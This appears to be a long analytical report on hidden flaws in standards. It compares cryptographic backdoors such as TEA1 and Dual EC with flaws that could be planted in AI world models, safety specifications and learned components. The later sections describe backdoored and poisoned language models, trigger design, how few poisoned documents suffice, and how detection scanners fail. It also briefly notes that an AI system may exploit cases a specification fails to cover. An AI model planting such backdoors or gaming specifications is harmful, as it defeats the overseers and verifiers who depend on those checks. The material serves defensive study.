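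After all this work, the flaw in the cipher TEA1 was easy to see. TEA1 accepts an 80-bit key but immediately compresses it into a 32-bit register, so an attacker has only about four billion possibilities to try. A single graphics card completed the search in 52 seconds. The 32-bit value it found unlocks one radio channel, and with the values from three channels, the researchers could recover the full 80-bit network key in another seven minutes.

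Nobody disputes that the reduction in TEA1's strength was deliberate. Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired the ETSI group responsible for TETRA, told Zetter in *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"* that TEA1 would not have been exportable with 80 bits of real strength. The reduction was a back door by the ordinary definition, although ETSI (2023) denies this and anyone who found it could use it. Customers thought they were buying an 80-bit cipher. Alich, Askeland and colleagues point out in *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1* that an openly declared 32-bit key would have satisfied the export rules just as well.

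The secrecy mainly hid the reduction from users. Manufacturers knew about it, and one of the developers told Crypto Museum that it was clearly visible in the code. Hackaday's *Did TETRA Have a Backdoor Hidden in Encrypted Police and Military Radios* (2023) notes that a leaked American cable from 2006, about the sale of Italian TETRA equipment to Iran, described the encryption as "less than 40-bits". Researchers in Bochum had also obtained TEA1 from an anonymous source and found the flaw, but did not intend to publish it. The absence of published attacks on a secret design is therefore almost no evidence that the design is sound.

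TEA1 dates from 1996 or 1997, so about 26 years passed before its users could learn how weak it was. For GEA-1, the delay was more than 20 years. By contrast, Russia published Streebog's table in 2012, and outsiders found hidden structure in it within about four years.

Another TETRA cipher, TEA3, shows how misleading an anomaly can be. Its substitution table gives the same output for two inputs, so one possible output never occurs. The repeated value and the missing one differ by a single bit, so the anomaly could be a copying error. One cryptographer told Zetter that the table "absolutely reeks of a deliberate backdoor" and expected an attack within a year. British government cryptographers told Murgatroyd that the table did not weaken the cipher, but they had an obvious reason to say so even if it did.

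When Alich and colleagues studied TEA3 in depth, they found that the 80-bit register holding the key splits into two 40-bit halves, which is odder than the repeated value. The register's contents therefore repeat after about 2^40 steps instead of up to 2^80. This would allow an attack on around three-quarters of all keys if the cipher's public starting value had at least 32 bits, but it has 29, and they found no practical way around that. They could not tell whether the designers had planned a weakness, made poor choices or deliberately stopped just short of making the cipher vulnerable.

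Users who no longer trusted the TETRA ciphers could add end-to-end encryption, which Murgatroyd recommended for high security, but this second layer helps only if somebody has reviewed it too. *Encryption Backdoor in Military/Police Radios* (Schneier, 2025) reports a later finding by the same Dutch researchers that at least one ETSI-endorsed product of this kind cuts its 128-bit key to 56 bits.

### Primes with a hidden trapdoor

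A planted flaw may go unnoticed even after full publication and years of study. Two computers can agree on a key by raising numbers to secret powers modulo a large prime p, and this method is secure only if discrete logarithms modulo p are hard to compute. In 1992 Daniel Gordon described how a designer could choose a prime that made them much easier to compute, without leaving an obvious sign.

The designer first picks two polynomials with a suitable form, then derives the prime p from them and publishes only p. The polynomials are the trapdoor, because anyone who has them can compute discrete logarithms modulo p with the special number field sieve, a faster version of the best general method. The standard estimate of the work for both methods is exp(c(ln p)^(1/3)(ln ln p)^(2/3)), where c is about 1.92 for the general method and 1.53 for the special one. By this rough formula, the special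 method takes about 200,000 times less work for a 1,024-bit prime.

In *A kilobit hidden SNFS discrete logarithm computation*, Fried, Gaudry and colleagues (2016) made a 1,024-bit prime with a hidden trapdoor and solved discrete logarithms for it in a little over two months on a university computing cluster. The prime looks random and meets the usual recommendations. As far as they know, nobody could detect the trapdoor without the polynomials used to construct the prime. Fried and colleagues reported in a 2017 talk that 80 per cent of TLS servers used one of ten primes, so a single bad prime could expose many users.

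A reviewer has to rely on how the prime was generated, because the trapdoor leaves no measurable difference between this prime and a random one. If the designer derives the prime by hashing a published seed, they can't get a trapdoored one by trying many seeds, because such primes are far too rare to find by chance.

### Simon and Speck at ISO

If examination cannot rule out a planted flaw, a reviewer may reject any design whose choices the contributor will not explain. ISO delegates did roughly this with Simon and Speck, two families of ciphers that the NSA published in 2013 for small devices. According to ESMT's *The NSA still gets their way when it comes to cryptographic standards*, the agency supplied neither a security analysis nor its design criteria, both of which cryptographers normally consider essential.

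The American delegation asked ISO to standardise the NSA's ciphers Simon and Speck, and the argument lasted three and a half years. Ashur and Luykx (2018), in *How we avoided a second Dual EC DRBG fiasco*, say that the NSA consistently refused to explain its decisions. After strong opposition, the agency released a rationale in 2017, but they thought it left many questions open. According to Tech Monitor, one disputed detail was the matrices Simon uses to derive a new key for each round of encryption. ISO rejected both ciphers in April 2018.

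Nobody had found a flaw in the ciphers. Neal Ziring of the NSA replied that the agency had analysed them for years, that academics had studied them since 2014, and that they were secure and efficient. The agency's own analysis could not reassure delegates who distrusted it, but the academic work was evidence in the agency's favour. Tomer Ashur, who represented Belgium, took the opposing view. East Carolina University quotes him as saying, "If you can't motivate your decisions, we can't trust you." He added that the Russians and Chinese were much more cooperative, but that judgement looked weaker after Perrin published his work on the Russian table.

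The refusal was also incomplete. A different part of ISO published standards for using Simon and Speck in radio-frequency identification tags in November 2018, according to the NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*. ISO/IEC confirmed the Simon standard in April 2024. A contributor whose design is rejected by one committee can submit it to another, so a government that wants to keep the design out of standards has to oppose it in every committee that considers it.

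### The costs of accepting and refusing

A reviewer can err by accepting a design with a hidden flaw or by refusing a sound one. Suppose p is the probability of a hidden flaw, L the loss from accepting a flawed design, and C the loss from refusing a sound one. The expected loss is pL from accepting and (1 − p)C from refusing, so the reviewer should refuse when p is greater than C/(C + L). If L is a hundred times C, the reviewer should refuse when the chance of a flaw is above about 1 per cent.

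The reviewer can rarely estimate p well but can often judge C more easily. ISO already had two standard ciphers for small devices, PRESENT and CLEFIA, so it lost little except some efficiency by refusing Simon and Speck. The delegates could therefore justify refusing them without believing that a back door was likely. In 1977, by contrast, American companies had no comparable public alternative to DES, and refusing it would have left many of them with weak encryption or none.

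A bad design may be hard to remove once accepted, so the harm can go beyond the secrets it exposes. Meijer and colleagues note that nobody can repair TEA1 without making it incompatible with existing equipment. To change ciphers, an operator has to update or replace every radio on the network, and there is no secure way to run the old and new ciphers side by side. Many operators could not have chosen the stronger TEA2 at the start, because ETSI restricted it to European public safety and military users.

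A simple rule of rejecting anything its contributor will not explain would have stopped both TEA1 and Dual EC, but it would also have stopped DES. IBM could not have justified DES's tables in 1977 without revealing differential cryptanalysis, which would have endangered other ciphers that had no protection against it.

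## Where a contributed world model or specification can hide a flaw

A weak cipher exposes the messages it is meant to protect, but a flawed world model or safety specification can do several kinds of harm, because governments would use it to decide which AI systems may operate.

### What a contributor could gain

A contributor might want its own powerful but unsafe system to pass, even though an accurate specification would prohibit it. If the shared model understates the danger, the contributor can keep using the system and still appear to comply. It might do this because it thinks the rules are too strict, or because it wants the system badly enough to accept the risk.

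A contributing government might also want a rival's safe system to fail a safety check. A model that exaggerates a danger specific to the rival's design would delay the rival and raise its costs, much as a biased product standard can keep foreign goods out of a market.

The aim closest to Dual EC is to create a hidden weakness in systems that the rival has certified. For example, a model of a power grid might leave out what happens when two particular lines fail together. If the rival certifies a grid controller against this model, the contributor knows that the certificate does not cover this failure, and may be able to cause it.

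Governments are more likely to discover a false failure than a false pass, because they have little reason to investigate a pass. A government whose system fails will want to know why, and tracing the failure back through the model should lead it to the exaggerated danger.

A deliberate flaw can also get past verification more easily than an accidental one. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, searched for bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs. They point out that a component can lack a property it was proved to have only if its code contains a mistake and the specification or verifier contains a matching mistake that hides it. Honest teams would have to make both mistakes by accident, but a contributor that writes the specification and builds a system to meet it can make them match deliberately.

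### A wrong number in a model of a cooled plant

For example, an AI system might control an industrial plant that needs constant cooling. In each normal hour, the plant has a 0.01 chance of overheating. If it overheats, the next hour ends in either failure or recovery. The true chance of failure in that hour is 0.02, but in the contributed model it is 0.00001. The specification allows at most a 0.1 per cent chance of failure over 1,000 hours.

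On average the plant is hot for about 9.9 of those 1,000 hours. If q is the chance that a hot hour ends in failure, the chance of a failure over the period is roughly 1 − (1 − q)^9.9. This is about 0.01 per cent with the model's figure for q, so the system passes easily, but about 18 per cent with the true figure.

The verifier correctly works out the model's consequences, and if each government wrote its own proof checker, both checkers would accept the certificate. The error is in one parameter, which might be among thousands, and its value, 0.00001, is believable for a well-built plant.

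The reviewer should ask where the number came from, as with an unexplained curve coefficient, but can also test this number because it is a claim about the world. If each hot hour independently carries a 2 per cent chance of failure, the chance that n hot hours pass without one is 0.98^n, which first falls below 5 per cent when n is 149. A reviewer who runs the plant, or a faithful test rig, hot for 149 hours therefore has a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. If the model were right, the chance of any failure in that test would be about 0.15 per cent, so a single failure would be strong evidence against it.

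Testing the hot hours directly is important because the plant would take about 15,000 hours, or 21 months, of normal operation to accumulate 149 of them. A reviewer who only watched normal operation for 1,000 hours would have an 82 per cent chance of seeing no failure.

Smaller errors take much longer to find:

| True chance of failure in a hot hour | Chance of failure over 1,000 hours | Hot hours needed for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure |
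|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 18% | 149 |
| 0.001 | 1% | 2,995 |
| 0.0002 | 0.2% | about 15,000 |

The last plant still exceeds the limit by a factor of two. A test of a few hundred hours can therefore expose a large error but cannot confirm the model's figure.

Wrong numbers also get through honest verification. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries promoted as formally verified. One was a wrong constant in the verified specification of ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on keys meant to resist quantum computers. Anyone could find that error by comparing the constant with the published standard. No published standard gives the failure rate of a particular plant, so a reviewer would need the contributor's data or a test to check it.

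### Behaviour that the model leaves out

If every hot hour in the model ended in recovery, the model would omit the transition from hot to failed and so would not be a sound abstraction of the plant.

To check soundness, the modeller first links every state of the real system to the model states that represent it. Whenever the real system can move from one state to another, the model must allow a corresponding move. The model may also allow moves that never happen in reality, which can cause false alarms but can't hide a failure.

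Dalrymple and colleagues therefore ask that a world model cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, allow too many possible outcomes rather than too few. For the plant, this means using the highest failure rate that the evidence allows instead of a best guess. This rule makes it harder to hide a danger but easier to exaggerate one, which a contributor could do to make a rival's safe system fail verification.

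Honest teams also leave out behaviour. Fonseca's team studied three systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep copies of data on several computers and make sure that the copies agree. The team found 16 bugs, 11 of them in the thin layer of unproved code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk.

Chapar's proof, for example, assumed a reliable network, but its servers used UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. When the network duplicated an old update, a server could apply it again and overwrite a newer one. A user could then see the reply to a message but not the message itself. Verdi's programmers assumed that the computer always finished writing a record to disk. If the computer crashed halfway through, the server found a partial record and crashed every time it restarted.

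Fonseca and colleagues wrote software to expose such errors. It duplicates and reorders messages, interrupts disk writes and returns false error reports, all of which a real operating system may do. Together with their other tests, it detected ten of the 11 bugs, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they designed the tests after finding the bugs. A reviewer can test a world model in the same way, by forcing the real system into unusual conditions and looking for behaviour that the model rules out, but will find omissions only in conditions that somebody thought to try.

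Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest monitoring the system in operation for signs that the world model is wrong, with a trustworthy backup ready to take over. This works if the omitted behaviour gives some warning, but in the plant the first sign that the model was wrong might be the failure itself.

### Requirements that never apply

Suppose a specification requires the controller to shut the plant down whenever the temperature exceeds 400 degrees. If the temperature in the world model never goes above 390, that condition never arises, so the specification is vacuous and every controller passes, including one that cannot shut anything down.

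A reviewer can test for this by replacing "shut the plant down" with another demand, such as "open every valve", and running the verifier again. If the system still passes whatever the demand is, the requirement was not constraining it.

Beer and colleagues, at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa, reported in 1997 that typically 20 per cent of specifications passed vacuously when engineers first verified a new hardware design. They said that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of its environment. That was probably too strong, because *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, reports that other studies found engineers did not regard every vacuous pass as a problem. A requirement might, for instance, concern a feature that a particular product lacks. *Bounded Loops* (2026) notes that vacuity checks have since become standard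 in commercial model checkers, which search a design's possible states for violations.

Contradictory assumptions have a similar effect, because anything can be proved from a contradiction. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a case from a project that uses AI to translate mathematics into formal proofs. One formal statement, about the zeros of certain functions, had passed a check that translated it back into ordinary language and compared the result with the original. A later review of the proof found that two of its assumptions contradicted each other. The project now replaces the conclusion of each theorem with a meaningless placeholder and tries the proof again. If the proof still works, it did not depend on the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions contradict each other.

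If a specification's requirements contradict each other, no system can pass. *Vero* (2026) reports an audit of formal specifications for 43 software projects. The audit confirmed 38 defective specifications across nine of the projects and also found six groups of specifications that no program could satisfy together. Some of the defective specifications omitted a condition on the permitted inputs, so a correct program failed on cases it was never meant to handle. Both governments would soon notice a contradiction that fails every system, but a missing condition that fails only one side's design is harder to recognise as a mistake.

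A verifier can also approve a system because nobody has specified what to check. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had an AI model write small programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks code against stated requirements for its results. On one set of tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs, but 94.7 per cent of the accepted programs stated no requirements for their results. For those programs, the verifier had confirmed other properties, such as that the program would eventually stop.

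Only 1.9 per cent of the accepted programs made a promise that referred to a condition defined in the separate specification. Vempaty and colleagues warn that this figure measures structure, not meaning, since a program can make a useful promise without referring to the specification. Even so, a reviewer learns very little from the word "verified" on a certificate without the list of what the verifier proved.

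### Definitions that are too narrow

A specification might forbid an AI system from releasing chemicals that harm people, but define harm as an injury that appears within 24 hours. The requirement applies to real situations, and the proof that the system meets it may be sound, but the system could still release a poison that takes longer than 24 hours to cause injury.

Vempaty and colleagues give a small example of the same defect. A program should return the largest number in a list, but its specification only says that the answer must not be negative. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 therefore meets the specification. In a second experiment they required every program to have a promise tied to the specification, and 11 to 15 per cent of the programs still failed hidden tests, depending on the set of tasks. The formal connection to a specification did not guarantee a correct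 program, though some of the failures may have had causes other than a poor specification.

Experts can also disagree about what a definition should include. IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once, although the code did so. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this behavior by changing seven lines, and the altered system still passed verification. They considered the omission a bug, but the developers replied that they had known about it and did not understand the property to include exactly-once execution. Two governments could have the same dispute over "harm" or "human control", and the reviewer might not be able to tell whether the contributor had chosen the narrower meaning on purpose.

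Some definitions are narrow because the writer had a particular system in mind. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examines specifications that AI models wrote after seeing both a requirement and a faulty program. When a specification wrongly accepted the program, it was more often because the program had misled the AI model than because the specification was too weak. If a contributor's experts know their own system best, they might make the same mistake and describe what it does instead of what it should do, without intending to cheat.

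A reviewer can find such gaps by deliberately breaking a safe system and checking whether it still passes. Fonseca and colleagues automated this by disabling random pieces of IronFleet's code. Their tool needed between 18 and about 8,000 attempts on average, depending on the function, to produce a version that had lost the protection but still passed. They also recommend that people who did not write a specification should write the tests for it.

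This will not find a harm that the reviewers never considered. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) lists what people still have to judge after a computer has checked its proofs: whether the specification is right, whether it covers the right properties, and which assumptions it relies on. The proofs show that the code computes the correct results, but not whether it leaks secrets through timing. The paper states this limit, so a user can look for other protection, but a contributor who wanted to hide a narrow definition would leave such a statement out.

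### Learned components, checkers and revisions

Some concepts are too hard to define by hand, so a specification may use a trained neural network to recognise them. For example, it might forbid a vehicle from moving when a person is in its path and rely on the network to identify people in camera images. If the developers trained the network mainly on daytime pictures, it may miss people at night. Testing it on new pictures can expose this kind of error but may not find a deliberately hidden trigger.

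The proof checker can be small, which makes it easier to review, but errors in the software around it can make it useless. IronFleet's build tool would approve any program, even one that asserted a falsehood, if the component that searched for proofs crashed. The tool read the first line of the results, which reported no errors, and stopped before the line about the crash. All the serious faults of this kind that Fonseca and colleagues found were in supporting software, not in the part that reasons about proofs.

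*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) also reports defects in the reasoning software itself. Philipp found them in three existing proof checkers and five solvers (programs that search for an answer or show that none exists) while using AI agents to build verified checkers. One solver produced valid proofs about a different problem from the one it had received. A reviewer therefore has to confirm both that the proof is valid and that the certificate refers to the exact world model and specification that both governments accepted.

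Philipp's main safeguard is two separately written checkers for most types of certificate, so a false proof has to pass both. The checkers are not fully independent, because the agents that wrote the second could read the formal definitions behind the first. Rival governments would be better protected if each wrote a checker without seeing the other's, although both could still misread the same ambiguous description. Each government should also test its checker on proofs known to be false.

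A later revision can add any of these flaws to a model that has already passed review, or make an old flaw more dangerous, as NIST's 2007 revision did with Dual EC. Even a routine change can do this. If engineers replace the plant's cooling system, somebody may update the chance of overheating but forget to update the chance that an hour of overheating ends in failure. A reviewer who looks only at the changed lines would miss this, so it is safer to rerun every proof and test on the whole model.

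Philipp freezes each specification after review and uses software to stop the AI agents from changing it. When he planted defects to try to defeat his safeguards, the verified checkers stopped every attack, but the tools that enforced the process let defects through in six places, which he then repaired. He points out that freezing a specification protects it from tampering but does not make it correct.

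### Where errors occur in verified software

Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs, of which 11 were in the connecting code, three in the verification tools and two in the specifications. Formal proof seems to have worked well where the teams applied it. In more than eight months of searching, the researchers found no errors in the parts that implemented the proved protocols, whereas users and developers of four comparable systems without proofs had reported 12 protocol bugs in a single year.

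More recent evidence is mixed. Kobeissi places nine of the vulnerabilities he describes in unproved code and four in the verified specifications and proofs. Cryspen, a company closely involved in one of the libraries he criticises, claims in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that large verified components have remained free of bugs over a decade of projects. Kobeissi's specific counterexamples count for more than a general claim from a company with a commercial interest, although his paper is a preprint. Both accounts place most of the bugs outside the proofs.

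A reviewer with limited time should therefore start with the specification and the places where the model meets the real world. But these studies cover honest mistakes in a handful of systems. A contributor hiding a flaw could choose where to put it, so the figures do not justify ignoring the rest.

### Expertise, motive and concealment compared with Dual EC

Rival governments with strong AI research of their own would depend less on each other for mathematics and software than NIST did on the NSA, but they might depend more on each other for facts. One good cryptographer could work out the Dual EC attack from a copy of the standard. Even a skilled reviewer can't work out how often a foreign plant fails when it overheats without data or access to a plant, and the contributor may control both.

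NIST's staff thought a back door unlikely, but a reviewer would be suspicious of a rival from the start. The motives also differ, because the NSA lost little if other people's encryption was weak, whereas a government that weakens an AI safety specification may suffer from the resulting accident. It therefore has less reason to falsify a model of a disease that would spread to its own population than a model of equipment that only its rival uses.

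A flaw is harder to hide in a readable world model than it was in Dual EC. No test of the generator's output could show whether anyone knew the secret value d, but a false statement about a plant conflicts with what the plant does, and a reviewer who tests the right conditions can find it. Such a flaw stays hidden only if the model is large, the relevant conditions are rare or the reviewer cannot test them.

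The intention behind a flaw is much easier to hide than the flaw itself, because honest mistakes are so common. Suppose a reviewer initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the contributor is dishonest. Suppose also that a dishonest contributor's model would certainly contain a particular kind of flaw, and an honest contributor's would contain it 20 per cent of the time. Finding the flaw raises the chance of dishonesty to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 36 per cent. The contributor could plausibly apologise, correct the mistake and carry on.

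Several flaws that all help the contributor are stronger evidence of intent. If honest mistakes were independent and equally likely to favour either side, five out of five would favour the contributor only about 3 per cent of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because an honest team is more likely to notice a mistake that makes its own system fail than one that lets it pass. The reviewer can ask for a correction without establishing intent, since an accidental flaw in a safety specification is also dangerous.

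### Flaws without a trapdoor value

An omitted transition has no trapdoor value, unlike Dual EC's back door, so anyone who finds the omission may be able to exploit it. If the contributor has certified its own systems against the same model, enemies who find the flaw can use it against those systems.

An AI system might also find the flaw. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once it becomes a target. A capable system searching for the best plan its specification permits may settle on the case the specification fails to cover, even if nobody told it to look there. The contributor cannot be sure its own systems would avoid doing the same.

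These dangers should deter a contributor that will itself rely on the shared model when running the same kind of system in the same conditions. A government with its own cooled plants would be foolish to certify them with a figure that hides an 18 per cent chance of failure. The deterrent is stronger if other experts have a good chance of finding the flaw and if an accident would affect people on both sides of the border.

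Shared exposure to a flaw is a much weaker deterrent if the contributor can protect itself privately. It could keep an accurate model for its own use, or fit its plants with an automatic shutdown and let the rival rely on the shared figure. The TETRA radio ciphers are a precedent: European police forces could use the stronger TEA2 while other operators relied on the weakened TEA1. Private protection may leave signs, however. If the contributor's plants all have an expensive safety device that seems unnecessary according to the model, the reviewer should ask why, although the contributor's engineers may just be cautious.

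A contributor may also not be deterred if only it can create the dangerous conditions. The power grid flaw, for instance, is of little use to someone who can't disable the two lines. Physical access then limits who can exploit the flaw, as d did in Dual EC, but less reliably, because another government may also gain access or a storm may bring down both lines.

A contributor that wants its own unsafe system to pass, by contrast, needs the flaw to apply to itself. It knows about the danger and may believe it can manage the risk. If others discover the flaw, the contributor could lose the certificate and perhaps the agreement, but by then it may have used the system for years.

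## Learned components and the limits of testing

A neural network inside a world model or specification is the closest match to Dual EC, because it can contain a back door that only one party can use. In the earlier vehicle example, the specification relies on a network to recognise people in camera images. Whoever supplied the network could have trained it to report an empty road whenever a certain pattern appears on someone's jacket. This pattern, called a trigger, serves the same purpose as Dual EC's trapdoor value. The network works normally on all other images, and a proof that treats its answers as correct remains valid.

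A reviewer can read a wrong failure rate in a specification and check it against observed failures. A neural network is harder to check because its behaviour comes from its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, and a reviewer learns almost nothing by reading them one by one.

The contributor also needs a way to get the trigger into the network's input. Anyone can wear a jacket on a public road, but feeding a chosen pattern to the temperature sensors inside a rival's plant would be much harder. A reviewer should therefore worry most about networks whose inputs come from places the contributor can reach.

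### The arithmetic of random testing

If a network gives a wrong answer on a share p of inputs, the chance that n random tests all miss the flaw is (1 − p)^n. When p is one in a million, a million tests miss it 37 per cent of the time and three million miss it 5 per cent of the time. A reviewer needs about 3/p tests for a 95 per cent chance of finding the flaw.

Triggers can easily be much rarer than one in a million. Language models read text in pieces called tokens, and a small model studied in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. If the trigger is a specific sequence of four tokens, a random four-token sequence matches it about once in 5.8 × 10^18 tries. A cryptographic trigger can be as hard to guess as a 128-bit key.

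| Share of inputs that reveal the flaw | Random tests for a 95 per cent chance of finding it | Time at a million tests a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 3 seconds |
| 1 in 5.8 × 10^18 | 1.7 × 10^19 | about 550,000 years |
| 1 in 2^128 | 10^39 | about 3 × 10^25 years |

These figures hold only if the tester knows the right answer to every test. For camera images, somebody usually has to supply those answers by hand, which makes even three million tests expensive.

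The share p also measures only how hard the flaw is to find. An accidental error on one input in a million would cause trouble about once in a million uses, but a contributor that knows the trigger can set off a planted flaw at any time.

### Back doors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some back doors in neural networks are as hard to detect as certain codes are to break. The results differ depending on whether the reviewer can only run the network or can also read its weights.

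If a reviewer can only submit inputs and observe outputs, a trainer can hide a back door in any classifier, a network that sorts inputs into categories. Whoever holds a secret key can then get the answer they want by changing any input slightly, and an observer who sees many of these altered inputs still cannot produce one from a new input. No efficient test will find even one input on which the altered network and the original disagree. The proof assumes only that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, exist, and most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

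A reviewer who reads the weights might notice the extra components that implement this back door, because the construction does not hide them. The reviewer still could not trigger the back door, just as nobody could use Dual EC's back door without knowing d.

The theorem about reading the weights covers far fewer networks, all with a single hidden layer (a row of units between the input and the output) whose random weights stay fixed during training. For random Fourier features, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) are hard. For random ReLU networks, it assumes that nobody can efficiently find a faint pattern hidden in random data. Under these assumptions, no efficient method can tell an altered network from an honestly trained one, even with all the weights and the training data.

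The trainer in this theorem can plant a back door while using the agreed algorithm and data, because only the random numbers need tampering with. A government could check every other part of the training and still receive a network with a back door. However, this back door is easy to copy, because anyone who sees one altered input next to its original can subtract the original from the altered input and apply the difference to other inputs.

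Further training does not reliably remove a back door. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to convert any network into one of similar size that computes the same function but that gradient descent, the standard training method, does not change. A reviewer would probably notice that training had no effect, though, and could treat that as a sign of tampering. The 2022 paper left open whether the back doors hidden in random weights can survive further training.

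### Later theory

Most modern networks have many layers. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) proved a stronger result for some of them. Their proof requires the first layer to compress its input and to have random weights that training never changes. The later layers must not greatly magnify or shrink the differences between inputs, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range.

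Whoever plants this back door can take any input and produce a very different one that the network treats as almost identical, so the network could treat a dangerous situation as safe. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can find such a pair efficiently. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that one of the 2022 back doors lacks this exclusivity, because people without its key can manipulate the network even more strongly than its owner.

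If the first layer compresses the input enough, even unlimited computing power would barely help a reviewer detect the newer back door. When the layer reduces n numbers to m, the best possible test has an advantage of roughly √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. Compressing a million numbers to a hundred gives an advantage of about 1 per cent. The demonstration network, which processed small pictures of clothing, compressed 784 numbers to 256, for which the formula gives 57 per cent. Its makers left the exact figure to later work, so the demonstration does not establish that a network of that size can hide a back door from a reviewer with unlimited computing power.

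*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) offers a similar but weaker guarantee for trained image classifiers, under which a reviewer with unlimited computing power might still find the backdoor. The paper also extends the theory to arbitrary networks and language models, but that extension remains impractical. It depends on obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that nobody can work out how it functions.

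All these constructions let the attacker choose random numbers or weights. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can only poison the training data by attaching false labels. The model must then learn the rule for which inputs are triggers from examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn, training cannot install it.

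Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the trigger depended on a single secret position in the text, both the attack and the defender's reconstruction succeeded. When it depended on a cryptographically hard rule, neither did better than chance. This helps a reviewer who controls the training. But the theorem does not help anyone detect a back door, and the defender needs examples of the trigger at work, which a reviewer who has never seen the back door used does not have.

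### Removing a back door without finding it

A reviewer may be able to remove a back door without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares its approach to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them.

A faulty program for adding numbers illustrates the idea. Suppose it gives wrong answers on 15 per cent of inputs, scattered at random. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. All three answers are correct about 61 per cent of the time. If the user repeats this with new values of u and takes the most common result, the chance of error quickly becomes negligible. An attacker who had corrupted the program's answer for one pair of numbers would gain nothing, because the user never enters that pair directly.

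The method works for a network only if the reviewer knows something about the true relationship the network is meant to learn. The proofs cover relationships that are close to linear or polynomial, and some that depend on only a few yes-or-no facts. They hold for any network, even one supplied by an enemy. The method might suit a network that predicts how a plant's temperature responds to its valves, but not one that recognises people, since nobody has a simple formula for what a person looks like in a photograph.

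A more familiar defence, called smoothing, adds random noise to each input and averages the answers. It protects against small changes to an input if the reviewer knows how small they will be. The 2024 paper points out that a malicious trainer can defeat smoothing by corrupting the answers for a whole neighbourhood of inputs.

### How little poisoned data is enough

A contributor can plant a back door without advanced cryptography. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch to measure how many poisoned documents are needed to plant one. The team included researchers from Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute.

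The researchers trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights on 6 to 260 billion tokens of text. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and behaved normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the attack worked on them with the same number of poisoned documents.

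The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text. If documents in that text averaged 1,000 tokens, there were about 260 million of them, and roughly one in a million was poisoned. A reviewer who read a million documents at random would have about a 38 per cent chance of missing every poisoned one.

Gibberish is a fairly harmless result, and a model with 13 billion weights is small by 2026 standards. The team also trained an existing 8-billion-weight model to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a back door that made a model switch from English to German.

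Filtering the data helps less than one might expect. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, June 2026), a policy report, considers a hypothetical model trained on 100 trillion tokens. If a filter removed 99.9 per cent of poisoned text, the attacker would need a thousand times as much, about 287 million tokens, which is still only 0.00029 per cent of the total. The calculation relies on the unproven assumption that 250 documents would be enough for a model almost 400 times larger than any in the experiment.

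It may also overstate how well the filter works, because a contributor that knows the filter's design can write poisoned documents that all get through. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model failed to remove the poisoned samples even after the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked.

### Detection tools and their error rates

Microsoft's scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, tries to extract poisoned examples that a language model memorised in training. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it identified 36 of 41 models poisoned to give fixed responses and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare, because a scanner that wrongly flagged 20 per cent of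 clean models would have about a one in 18 chance of flagging none of the 13.

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a network has a back door. If the scanner misses 5 in 41 back doors and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1.3 per cent. But this holds only if the contributor's back door resembles the ones used to test the scanner. If the contributor designed it to evade the scanner, a clean result is almost no evidence that the network is safe.

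*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tested a released scanner, apparently the same one, on 18 models that misbehaved when given a certain task, without needing a trigger phrase. Their median score was 0.14, against 0.17 for clean models, so the scanner could not tell the two groups apart. It also missed two of four models that did have trigger phrases, even though both models' triggers worked every time.

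Khilar, an independent researcher, searches for triggers without running the suspect model. The method compares the suspect model's weights with those of the trusted model it was trained from, using a few other models trained from the same starting point to judge which changes are normal. In tests on two small language models, it found part of the trigger for each of 14 ordinary back doors and raised no false alarms on six clean models.

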